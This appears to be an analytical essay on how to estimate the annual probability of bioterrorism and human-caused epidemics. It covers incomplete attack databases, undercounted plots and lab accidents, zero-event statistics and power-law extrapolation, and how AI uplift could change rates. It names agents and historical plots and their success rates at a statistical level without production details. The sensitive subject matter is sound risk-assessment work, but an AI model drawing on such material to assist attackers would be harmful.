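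Binder argues that failed and abandoned plots may teach more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. There are few biological successes to study, and a failure can show where people got stuck or what they did instead. Binder identifies 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2016, for example, a couple in Britain planned a ricin attack and then switched to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan in favour of a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to chemicals when the bomb plan failed. Binder thinks that many successful bombers may have considered a CBRN weapon first, though nobody has demonstrated this. If they did, the number of people who have thought about biological weapons is much larger than the number in the database, but most of them chose an easier method.

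START's coding rules make the plots better evidence about intent than about ability. As Tin and colleagues explain, the researchers record the agent that the attacker wanted, even if the attacker ended up with a different one, so a plotter who wanted a dangerous pathogen but obtained something much less dangerous would still be listed under the pathogen. Ricin accounts for 51 of the 123 biological events up to 2020. In another 32, more than a quarter of the total, the agent is unknown, and a reader can't tell whether these were serious projects or vague talk.

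### Attacks that came to light late

Carus lists three cases to show how incomplete his survey must be. In 1932 the Japanese military reportedly tried to infect members of a League of Nations commission, but the public didn't learn of it until 1994. In the two more recent cases, investigators took a year to connect the outbreak in Oregon to the Rajneeshees, and Japanese police learned of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks only after the cult had collapsed and former members confessed.

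Aum's case is an especially strong reason to doubt the count. The cult tried repeatedly to spread disease in one of the world's largest cities, and no one noticed. If it had not also released sarin in the subway, there might have been no investigation and no confessions, and the record might not include these attempts, which are now the best-known failures in the history of bioterrorism.

There is reason to expect more cases like this. Bombers usually want people to know there was a bomb, but Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, because the plan often depends on people believing the outbreak is natural. Doctors may treat a successful attack as ordinary disease, and a failed one may leave nothing to see.

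Late disclosure also affects the trend. START's researchers searched back to January 2000 for cases they had missed or that had only recently become public, and they expect such delays to continue. Counts for the most recent years are therefore likely to be too low. I doubt this explains a decline of more than 20 years, but it is a good reason not to read much into a low count for 2022 or 2023.

### One attack or many

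The 33 attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years are not all independent events. Ciottone and colleagues note that anthrax was the most common agent and that a single suspected perpetrator in the United States was behind the vast majority of reported attacks. That person was presumably the sender of the 2001 letters. The same dataset has only one event in Japan, where Tucker counted ten attempted releases by Aum Shinrikyo. The database therefore counts the American campaign as many events but Aum Shinrikyo's as one at most.

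The right unit to count depends on the forecast. An analyst may reasonably count letters or releases separately to forecast how often emergency services will be called out, but should probably count each attacker once to forecast how often someone new will attempt a biological attack.

Mixed events cause a different kind of double counting. If a group explored both a chemical and a biological agent, Tin and colleagues counted the event under both headings. Their four categories add to 632 events, but the database then held only 565. The deaths by category add to 984, four more than the total of 980.

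Even that total depends on a coding decision. Binder gives a lower figure, 546 deaths, for the same database over a longer period. He counts only deaths from CBRN effects, so the larger total probably includes people killed by explosives or bullets in the same attacks. Forecasters who combine sources could also count events twice. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, merged an earlier START database with several others to study biological terrorism, and anyone doing this has to check whether two differently worded entries describe the same attack.

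### Disputed cases and disputed motives

Some famous cases probably never happened. Tucker's project commissioned detailed studies of seven terrorist groups or individuals that had supposedly acquired or used biological agents, and two of the cases appear to be apocryphal. One came from a customs informant, who said that the Weather Underground, an American left-wing group, had tried in 1970 to obtain agents from an army laboratory to contaminate city water supplies. The other was a report, later repudiated by the German government, that a member of Germany's Red Army Faction had made botulinum toxin in a Paris safe house.

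Carus found the same problem on a larger scale, and could substantiate only 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases. One source had listed a 1973 incident in Naples as biological terrorism, when in fact officials had negligently let cholera-contaminated water spread. In other cases, investigators can trace an infection to its source and still not know whether the case belongs in the count. At least six patients of a Florida dentist caught HIV in the late 1980s, and American health officials believe he infected them but could never establish whether he did so on purpose.

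At least one Polish official claimed that the resistance killed 200 Germans with biological agents during the Second World War, but the claim is disputed and nobody has confirmed it. If it is true, and if a wartime resistance movement counts as a non-state attacker, these were the deadliest non-state biological attacks on record, killing about 40 times as many people as the anthrax letters. Even so, 200 deaths is far below the thresholds that forecasters usually have in mind.

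Motive is also disputed, and it determines which database an event goes into. START began a separate database for purely criminal events, which has 71 so far, mainly from 2014 to 2023. About 29 of them involved a biological agent, always a toxin and most often ricin. Binder notes that four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 were unambiguously criminal, so they don't appear in the terrorism count.

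The ideological filter can remove the most capable people. Binder concludes that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. In START's records, 12 individuals carried out CBRN plots that killed five or more people each, and all 12 had a criminal motive. A forecast of terrorism can leave criminals out of its reference class, but a forecast of deaths should include them because it counts deaths whatever the attacker's motive.

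### Correcting for unseen attempts

Counts of anything short of a successful attack probably miss far more real cases than they include false ones. For example, Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, uses a list on Wikipedia to count about 8 public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than 10 people in the country intend to use ricin each year, over 30 times the number of public incidents.

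The missing cases could be real even if nobody conspired to hide them. According to an FBI report that Righetti quotes, state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Police may also prefer not to publicise a case. But Righetti doesn't say which experts gave the higher figure or what they based it on, so outsiders can't check it.

The correction itself is simple:

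true rate = observed rate ÷ share detected

Here "detected" means that the case became public. If half of all ricin cases become public, the true rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6 a year. If 10% do, it is 3 a year, and if 3% do, it is 10 a year. The experts' belief therefore implies that about 97% of cases never become public. The formula assumes that the observed cases are genuine and that the share detected stays constant over time, neither of which is quite true.

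The starting figure may also be too low. Ricin featured in about 20 of the events in START's criminal database, most of which covers a single decade. Binder doesn't say how many of those 20 were American, but 62% of all events in the database were. If the same share holds for ricin, there were about 12 public American cases in roughly ten years, or a little over one a year. The experts' figure of 10 would then imply a detection rate of about 12%, which is easier to believe than 3%. Some of the apparent secrecy may therefore be the result of an incomplete list of public cases.

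Forecasters can estimate how often attacks and attempts occur by dividing the number of known cases by the share detected, but they need independent evidence of that share. Carus considered it impossible to work out how many cases he had missed. Without such evidence, forecasters have to guess the share, so their estimate of frequency is also a guess.

It also needs care because some kinds of event are more likely to be detected than others. Suppose START has recorded all 28 biological attacks since 1990 but only some of the plots. The table treats the other 104 biological events as plots and uses illustrative figures to show what happens as the share of plots recorded falls.

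| Share of plots recorded | True number of plots | Attacks | Share of attempts that became attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 104 | 28 | 21% |
| 50% | 208 | 28 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,040 | 28 | 2.6% |
| 3% | about 3,470 | 28 | 0.8% |

Accounting for unseen plots raises the estimate of how many people want to carry out an attack and lowers the estimate of how often an attempt leads to one. The number of attacks is the same in every row. A forecaster who corrects only the first estimate will predict far too many attacks. If 10% of plots were recorded, there would be 1,068 attempts, and applying the uncorrected success rate of 21% would give about 226 attacks instead of the actual 28.

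The recorded success rates are probably too high. Righetti calculates from an earlier version of START's data that 20% of biological attempts succeeded in obtaining a weapon, and from Carus's cases that 57% of interested terrorists acquired an agent. He warns that successes tend to be overrepresented in databases because they are easier to observe, and he treats Carus's figure as an overestimate. Missing unnoticed releases would have a similar effect. If another group did what Aum did without being caught, counting its releases would raise the number of attacks and lower the estimated chance that an attack harms anyone.

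AI's effect on the number of attacks depends partly on how many attempts there have been. If there have been only about 130, few people want a biological weapon and a fair share of them get as far as using one. If there have been thousands, lack of ability has stopped many people, and a tool that made such people more capable could have a much bigger effect. The ricin undercount therefore matters even though ricin can't cause an epidemic.

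The correction doesn't change the most important count, the number of non-state attacks with 100,000 deaths, because that count is zero, and zero divided by any share is still zero. It isn't much needed there anyway. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be very hard to miss, although people might not realise that someone had caused it.

### Laboratory exposures nobody reported

Questions about "human-caused" epidemics also cover accidents, for which there is better evidence of how much goes unrecorded. Manheim and Lewis list 71 events from 1975 to 2016, mostly accidents in research laboratories. A review of the medical literature had found only three of them. Laboratory workers may keep quiet for fear of blame, and their institutions for fear of losing money or reputation. Many of the American cases became public only because campaigners requested the records from universities.

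Manheim and Lewis also discuss an anonymous survey of laboratories in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012. Before the survey, three laboratory-acquired infections in the country had been publicly reported. Respondents described another 74 to 95, of which 19 to 26 involved pathogens from a high-risk class that includes tuberculosis and rabies. About 3% to 4% of the total had therefore become public. The survey included clinical as well as research laboratories, so the figure may not hold for research alone, and it certainly can't be assumed to hold for terrorist plots. It does show that a detection rate as low as 3% is possible, even among people who have committed no crime.

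As with plots, the more exposures there are, the smaller the chance that any one of them leads to disaster. American government reports since 2008 describe hundreds of possible releases a year, but only about 1% of these led to an infection. For an epidemic to follow, the infected worker has to pass the disease on, and then the outbreak has to escape control. If accidents are 30 times as common as the public record suggests, and large epidemics from them are as rare as they appear, the chance that an accident causes a large epidemic is about a thirtieth of what the record implies.

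The big exception among the 71 events is the influenza epidemic of 1977 and 1978, which infected millions of people. Researchers are now almost certain that human action introduced the virus, but they don't know whether it came from a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. If the epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, it belongs in the count of human-caused epidemics whichever explanation is right. The link to vaccine trials emerged only decades later, so someone compiling that count in the 1980s could easily have left the epidemic out.

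## Turning few or no events into an annual probability

No non-state biological attack has killed 100,000 people, so dividing the number of such attacks by the number of years on record gives an annual rate of zero. Hardly anyone believes the true probability is zero. The same problem arises when estimating the risk for a surgeon who has never lost a patient or an airline that has never had a fatal crash. Statisticians have several ways to get a usable number from such a record, but these methods give different answers.

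Suppose the event is a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, and the record covers the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. The count is zero if we leave out, for now, the two disputed cases, Covid-19 and the 1977 influenza epidemic.

### The Poisson model and the rule of three

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. If the rate is r per year, the probability of exactly k events in T years is

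e^(−rT) × (rT)^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718. For zero events this shrinks to e^(−rT). At a rate of 1% a year, for example, 80 years would bring 0.8 events on average, and the chance of a completely clean record would be e^(−0.8), or 45%.

A forecaster can also use the formula to find how high the annual rate would have to be for a record with no events to be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5%, rT must be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Over 80 years, that is a rate of about 3.7% a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, as long as n is above 30.

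The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new one on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Anyone who took that bound as the best estimate would reject the new agent after a trial with no serious reactions.

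*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when a forecaster combines several bounds. Multiplying an upper bound on the chance of a release by an upper bound on the chance that it spreads gives an estimate far more pessimistic than either bound is on its own.

A cautious estimate of one input can make the final answer less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms. Using the rule of three, which sets the false-alarm rate high, that chance was 1.8%. Using a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test, it was 5.3%.

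Overestimating today's risk could similarly make the effect of AI look small. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, and that it would rise to about 1.0% if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. An official who put today's risk at 3.7% to be cautious would consider the extra 0.85 percentage points fairly minor, even though Righetti's figures imply an almost sevenfold increase.

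The Poisson model's assumption of independence is also doubtful for terrorism, because attackers repeat themselves and inspire imitators. If catastrophes came in clusters of three, an average of 3.7% a year would mean that new clusters began at only about 1.2% a year. The chance of 80 years without a catastrophe would then be 37% instead of 5%. So if attacks cluster, a long quiet period is weaker evidence of a low average rate than the rule of three implies.

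### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

A forecaster can start with a prior over possible annual probabilities and update it on the historical record. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This leads to his rule of succession, under which, if an event occurred in s of the past n years, the chance of one next year is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no events in 80 years, the chance is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

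The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1. With this prior, the formula becomes (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1) and gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

These rules are easier to judge if we think of them as adding imaginary data to the record. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding two years, one of which contained a catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior adds one year containing half a catastrophe. These additions make little difference when the real record has hundreds of events. But when it has none, the imaginary event is the only one, so halving it roughly halves the estimate. Some statisticians use a prior that adds nothing, which gives an estimate of zero when the record has no events.

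Winkler and colleagues argue that such priors, which people often choose because they seem neutral, are not neutral in zero-event problems, since they give very different answers and each implies a belief that nobody holds. Before looking at any evidence, someone using Laplace's or Jeffreys' prior would have to think the annual chance of a catastrophic epidemic was as likely to be above 50% as below it.

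Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study for the Pentagon by a group of scientists who advise the US government, gives the general version of the formula, which adds one imaginary observation to each outcome. With two outcomes, "epidemic" and "no epidemic", the estimate is 1.2%. If the forecaster splits the first outcome into epidemics caused by accidents, by states and by terrorists, there are three imaginary epidemics in 84 years, and the estimated total risk triples to 3.6% even though the record is the same.

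Winkler and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects the forecaster's beliefs. In the contrast agent example, they start from the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the rule-of-three bound.

For epidemics there is no old agent to start from, so forecasters will start with quite different priors. One forecaster's prior might carry the same weight as having seen one event in 333 years, a rate of 0.3%. Adding 80 years without an event lowers the rate to one in 413 years, or 0.24%. The same 80 years lower high estimates more than low ones. A forecaster who began at 1.5% (one event in 67 years) would fall to 0.68%, while one who began at 0.03% would barely move.

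### How little a clean record separates rival forecasts

The table shows how likely an 80-year record with no events would be at various annual rates.

| Annual rate | Probability of no events in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 98% |
| 0.3% | 79% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 1.5% | 30% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Two of these rates come from a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which the median expert gave 0.3% as the baseline and 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities. A record with no events is about 2.6 times as likely at 0.3% as at 1.5%. Given this likelihood ratio, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should end up about 72% confident in the lower one. A single persuasive argument about how hard it is to make a weapon could easily outweigh this evidence.

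The likelihood ratio favouring an annual probability of 0.03% over one of 0.3% is only 1.24, which would move the same person from 50% to about 55% confidence in the lower rate. Yet the two rates differ by a factor of ten, and a government might reasonably spend very different amounts depending on which it believed. A record would need to run for about 850 years without an event to favour the lower rate by even ten to one.

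Most of the forecasts that people disagree about fall in this range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts into annual rates. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters' rate for 2030 to 2050 is 0.06% and the biorisk experts' is 0.35%. Even 80 years without such an event would be only about 1.26 times as likely under the superforecasters' rate as under the experts'. Righetti's 90% range for lone attackers without further help from AI is 0.02% to 1.4% a year. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, but 80 years without an event would be only about three times as likely at the bottom as at the top.

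The historical record rules out high rates. If catastrophes of this kind happened once a decade on average, 80 years without one would be extremely unlikely, and an average of one every 25 or 30 years is also hard to believe. But the record does little to distinguish between rates below about 1% a year, so a forecast of 0.3% rests mostly on judgement.

Even these modest ratios probably overstate how much the historical record helps. The 1.5% is a forecast for a world with more capable AI than existed during the 80 years, so a forecaster may want to give the older years less weight. The experts who said 0.3% also already knew that no such attack had happened, so lowering their number because of the clean record would count the same evidence twice.

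### Counting Covid-19 as part of an event

If the definition includes accidents, the count may not be zero. Williams describes how the tournament counted a disputed laboratory escape as a fraction of an event, and the table applies that method to Covid-19. The probabilities in the first column are illustrative, not estimates of where the virus came from.

| Probability that people caused Covid-19 | Events ÷ years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
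|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 0.38% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1.25% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

If a forecaster gives the outbreak a 30% chance of counting as an event, dividing events by years gives 0.38% a year, which is above the experts' baseline of 0.3%. A forecaster could therefore defend that baseline on a moderate suspicion about this one outbreak alone.

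If we were certain that people had caused Covid-19, the comparison between rival forecasts would change even more. Exactly one event in 80 years is about twice as likely at 1.5% a year as at 0.3%, so the evidence would then favour the higher rate. It is also about eight times as likely at 0.3% as at 0.03%, so one confirmed event would distinguish those two forecasts far better than 80 years without one.

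Using Covid-19 to estimate how often laboratory accidents cause epidemics is partly circular. Someone who thinks they hardly ever do will reasonably need stronger evidence to believe that one caused Covid-19, so the probability they assign to that origin partly reflects the rate they are trying to estimate. Two people who start with different rates can read the same evidence, disagree about the origin of Covid-19 for that reason, and then each cite it in support of their own rate.

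The 1977 influenza epidemic, which people almost certainly started, could matter more. If it killed 100,000 people, it adds nearly one event to the count, which would raise Laplace's estimate to about 2.4% without counting Covid-19. These epidemics don't affect a forecast that covers only deliberate attacks by terrorists, unless the forecaster thinks terrorists may have caused one of them.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

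If there are no large attacks on record, a forecaster can try to extrapolate from the smaller ones that did happen. If attacks become rarer in a regular way as they get larger, the pattern among small attacks might be used to estimate how often a huge one will occur. Seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes this way, because small earthquakes are common enough to count and large ones seem to follow the same curve.

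The death tolls of terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people, but attacks far deadlier than the average are much more common than they would be if death tolls followed a bell curve. A power law is one heavy-tailed distribution. Under a power law, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−b), so making x ten times larger always divides the chance by 10^b. A smaller b means a heavier tail.

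*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses this approach to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. It draws on a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The largest in the database is the attack on New York, with 2,749 deaths. The next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

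A simplified version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks, out of 13,274, that killed at least ten people. For these attacks, b is about 1.4, so the chance that any one of them kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4), or roughly 1 in 2,600. Across 994 attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.38, which by the Poisson formula gives a 32% chance of at least one.

The full method allows for uncertainty about the curve. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to the upper end of each sample. They calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the removed one under each curve, then averaged the results. They tried three kinds of curve because they couldn't tell from the data which was right. The chance was 30% and 35% under two versions of the power law,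 19% under a stretched exponential, and 11% under a log-normal, so the attack was unusual but not an extreme outlier under any of them.

This result shows that past attacks can sometimes help estimate the chance of one much larger than the rest. But the extrapolation was only from 500 deaths to about 2,750. If the simplified curve continued to 100,000 deaths, a terrorist attack that deadly, with any kind of weapon, would occur about once in 16,000 years, a rate of 0.006% a year. The other two curves fall faster, so they would give lower rates, and the data don't show which curve holds that far out.

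Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The Risk of Catastrophic Terrorism*, applied a related method to about 26,000 observations from 1968 to 2006 and concluded that a credible worst case would kill about 5,000 to 10,000 people. Treating that range as a limit would rule out an attack with 100,000 deaths, whereas extending a power law would imply that such an attack is rare but possible.

The forecast depends as much on the assumed number of attacks as on the curve. JASON had done a rougher version of the same calculation and put the chance of another attack on that scale in the following ten years at about 7%. Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012 to 2021 was 19% to 46%, if attacks continued at their 2007 level. The two forecasts use almost the same power law, but JASON assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year, the average since 1968, while Clauset and Woodard assumed about 2,000, a level due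 largely to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. When Clauset and Woodard assumed 400 a year, their forecast fell to between 4% and 12%.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians who discussed the work when it came out questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are really independent draws from a single distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) describes a problem with predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to believe in a strong sense that attacks are independent draws from one distribution, but they think the assumption holds well enough for the whole world over several decades. They got a similar answer using only data from before 1998, which supports the assumption.

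### From one attack a year to extinction

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie extrapolate much further in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). One of their three methods for estimating the risk of human extinction from a biological attack is what they call a "naive" power law. They assume one attack a year and take b to be about 0.5, based on earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. They assume that one in ten such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

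At 100,000 deaths, the same assumptions give an annual rate of 1 in 316, or 0.32%. This is almost exactly the experts' baseline, but the agreement does not confirm the estimate.

It is probably a coincidence, because the model fits smaller attacks badly. A value of 0.5 implies that about a third of attacks, or about 13 of the 42 incidents on their list, should have killed at least ten people. The deadliest, the anthrax letters, killed five. If the curve starts instead from one deadly attack in the 43 years the list covers, the rate at 100,000 deaths drops to about 0.007% a year.

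The model also implies a much higher risk than Clauset and Woodard found. It gives a 53% chance of at least one biological attack as deadly as the New York attack in any 40-year period. When Clauset and Woodard analysed each type of weapon separately, they got 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons combined, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. They urged strong caution about using even that estimate as a forecast.

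Part of the trouble may be a confusion between deaths and casualties. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, but the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 people, and the other casualties were injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which compared weapons by the number of people killed or injured. Chemical and biological attacks can make large numbers of people ill without killing many, so a curve fitted to casualties will have too heavy a tail for deaths.

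Also, only about 22 of the 10,878 attacks in that study (0.2%) involved a chemical or biological agent. An estimate of b based on so few attacks can easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. At 100,000 deaths, changing b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the rate from 0.32% to 1% a year, and changing it to 0.6 lowers the rate to 0.1%.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they use them only to compare the value of different kinds of spending. They also call the model conservative because it leaves out technology that might make biological weapons easier to build. It may be conservative about the future, but it predicts many more deadly attacks in the past than actually occurred.

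### Whether attacks that don't spread can say anything about epidemics

When an agent doesn't spread from person to person, the number of victims depends on how much of it the attackers make and how many people they expose. Hurting ten times as many people is harder, which is a plausible reason for attacks to become rarer fairly regularly as their size increases.

In an epidemic started by an attack, most victims catch the disease from other people, not from the attacker. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people. If each case infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases. If each infects 1.5 others and nothing slows the spread, the 20th round of infections alone has more than 300,000 cases. The attack is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the disease and how people respond to it. Outbreaks therefore tend either to stay small or to become very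 large, and a single smooth curve describes their sizes poorly.

Japan's wartime attacks on Chinese towns are a small test of whether contagious attacks need their own curve, because some of them used plague. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report an average of 330 casualties per attack, and one attack that led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, about 90 times the average. This doesn't prove that a separate curve is needed, since a power law with a b of 0.5 would put about one in ten attacks of at least 330 casualties above 30,000. But a forecaster who knew only about the smaller attacks would have had no good reason to choose such a heavy tail.

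According to JASON's study, a smooth curve for all terrorism is a mixture of several curves, one for each kind of attack. This causes no problem as long as the data include every kind. But if one kind is too rare to have happened yet and tends to be enormous when it does, the curve can greatly understate the risk. JASON's example is a terrorist nuclear weapon, and an attack that starts an epidemic fits equally well. The equivalent for earthquakes is the shock from a huge asteroid, which records of ordinary tremors would not help predict.

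Forecasters can still learn something from the small attacks about the steps that small and large attacks share, which are acquiring an agent, producing it and releasing it before the police intervene. The small attacks are very little help in estimating how many people a successful attack with a contagious disease would kill. Natural epidemics are probably a better guide to that than anthrax letters.

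### Why nobody can check the answer

In June 2007, a Pentagon programme began work on anticipating how terrorists might get and use weapons of mass destruction over the next ten years. It asked JASON for a study, and JASON replied in 2009 that models predicting events that have never happened cannot be validated, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON thought it was misguided to argue, as some people had, that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific standards. It also warned against building models too early at the expense of careful data collection.

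This applies to every estimate from 0.006% to 3.7%. Whether the true rate is 0.03%, 0.3% or 1.5% a year, the next decade will most likely pass without a catastrophe. JASON did not conclude that numbers are useless. Earthquake estimates help engineers write building codes even though nobody can say when the next earthquake will come. But seismologists also have maps of faults and some understanding of the physics, and JASON could find nothing comparable for terrorists.

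JASON suggested predicting smaller events that happen often enough to check, and stating openly how they connect to the large event. For bioterrorism, it proposed using hoaxes, statements of intent, attempts to obtain restricted materials and failed attacks. If a model correctly predicted next year's plots, that would be some reason to trust its estimate of how many people try, but no further reason to trust its estimate of whether a release would start an epidemic, because none of the smaller events involves a disease spreading.

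## What the greater frequency of chemical attacks shows

Terrorists have used chemicals far more often than biological agents. If the main reason is that biological weapons are harder to make and use, AI that removed some of the difficulty would make biological attacks much more common, and forecasters could use the hundreds of chemical cases to estimate roughly how common. But there are several other plausible reasons for the gap.

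### The size of the gap

Binder reports that 76.9% of the 593 events in START's database involved a chemical agent and 22.3% a biological one. Among the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, the shares were 83.5% and 9.9%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of events.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots | about 456 | about 132 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | about 237 | 28 |
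| Share of events that reached an attack | 52% | 21% |

The categories overlap because the plotters explored both kinds of agent in 51 events. A group that considered both and then used a chemical counts as a biological event without a biological attack, which makes biological attacks look harder than they were. In the most extreme case, all 51 events would have ended in a chemical attack and none in a biological one. Removing them from both categories would then leave 186 attacks from 405 chemical events (46%) and 28 attacks from 81 biological events (35%), a much smaller gap.

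Chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by about 8.5 to 1. There were about 3.45 times as many chemical events, and each was about 2.45 times as likely to reach an attack, which multiplies to 8.5. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gap therefore comes from what people set out to do rather than how often they reached an attack.

Difficulty may also influence which weapon terrorists choose in the first place. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), terrorists choose chemicals over other unconventional weapons mainly because they think chemicals are easier to get and use. If AI made biological weapons seem easier to get and use without making them so, more people might start biological plots and then fail, so plots would increase more than attacks.

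A forecaster can draw two rough scenarios from these numbers. If the same people had plotted biological attacks, but the share who went on to attack had been as high as among chemical plotters, there would have been about 69 biological attacks in 35 years instead of 28. If as many people had also plotted biological attacks as chemical ones, there would have been about 237, or nearly seven a year. The second scenario assumes that difficulty, real or perceived, explains the whole gap between biological and chemical attacks.

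### A few groups account for much of the chemical record

At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43%, took place during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Cambodia. Binder complains that researchers have long confused insurgents' use of these weapons with terrorism. Insurgent groups often have more money than terrorist cells and safer places to work, and they fight soldiers as well as attacking civilians. Binder found very little evidence that insurgents worked seriously on biological weapons. He attributes this mostly to their limited technical resources, but says they may also have judged biological weapons less useful.

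Five organisations carried out about half of the roughly 200 chemical attacks that the National Academies count from 1990 to 2020. Islamic State carried out 31, the East Turkistan Liberation Organization 21, the Taliban 17, Aum Shinrikyo 16 and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge 15. All 24 events involving butyric acid, a foul-smelling industrial chemical, were also attacks. These probably largely overlap with the 22 attacks by anti-abortion extremists, who used the smell to shut clinics. Attacks of this kind seem to offer little evidence about how hard it is to kill people with disease.

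The next table removes these groups of attacks one at a time. It is a rough illustration because it assumes that every attack in an insurgency was chemical and subtracts counts that stop in 2020 from totals that run to 2024. It also assumes that START recorded Aum Shinrikyo's ten biological attempts separately, which seems likely because the database has 27 attacks in Japan.

| Attacks included | Chemical | Biological | Ratio |
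|---|---|---|---|
| All | 237 | 28 | 8.5 to 1 |
| Without insurgencies | 115 | 28 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Also without butyric acid | 91 | 28 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Also without the East Turkistan group | 70 | 28 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Also without Aum Shinrikyo | 54 | 18 | 3 to 1 |

Excluding wars and a few unusual campaigns, chemical attacks are about three times as common as biological ones. This may be the better comparison, because an insurgent group that wants to stop an advancing army has no obvious reason to switch to disease just because disease has become easier to produce. If so, making biological weapons as easy to produce and as popular as chemical ones would roughly triple the number of biological attacks.

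### Chemicals that somebody else has already made

At least 90 of the 200 or so chemical attacks used toxic industrial chemicals, which factories make in large quantities for ordinary purposes, so the attackers didn't have to make a weapon from scratch. Chlorine reached the point of use in 66% of the events that involved it (27 of 41). Sarin, which Aum Shinrikyo had to make for itself, reached that point in 20% (4 of 20), almost exactly the same rate as biological agents.

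This comparison suggests that the important difference may be whether an attacker can find the material or has to produce it. AI could help with production, but it can't make a dangerous pathogen as easy to find as an industrial chemical. If so, better advice might raise the share of biological plots that reach an attack, but probably not to the level for chlorine plots.

The pattern has exceptions. Sodium and potassium cyanide are also industrial chemicals, yet only 4 of the 37 events involving them led to an attack, a lower share than for biological agents. VX, a nerve agent which is much harder to obtain, was used in 9 of 14 events. Access to a material is evidently not enough to produce an attack, and groups that lack it at first sometimes still carry one out. These numbers are small, though, so one persistent group can change a percentage a great deal.

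Criminal cases are a useful check because they remove insurgency and ideology from the comparison. In START's database of criminal events, about 39 of 44 chemical events (89%) ended in an attack, compared with 9 of 29 biological events (31%). All of those biological events involved toxins, so fear of starting an epidemic can't explain the difference either. This is decent evidence that biological attacks are harder to carry out, but differences in how cases come to light may make the chemical rate look too high. The authorities can prosecute someone for possessing ricin before they have harmed anyone, whereas a person with a common chemical may attract no attention until they use it.

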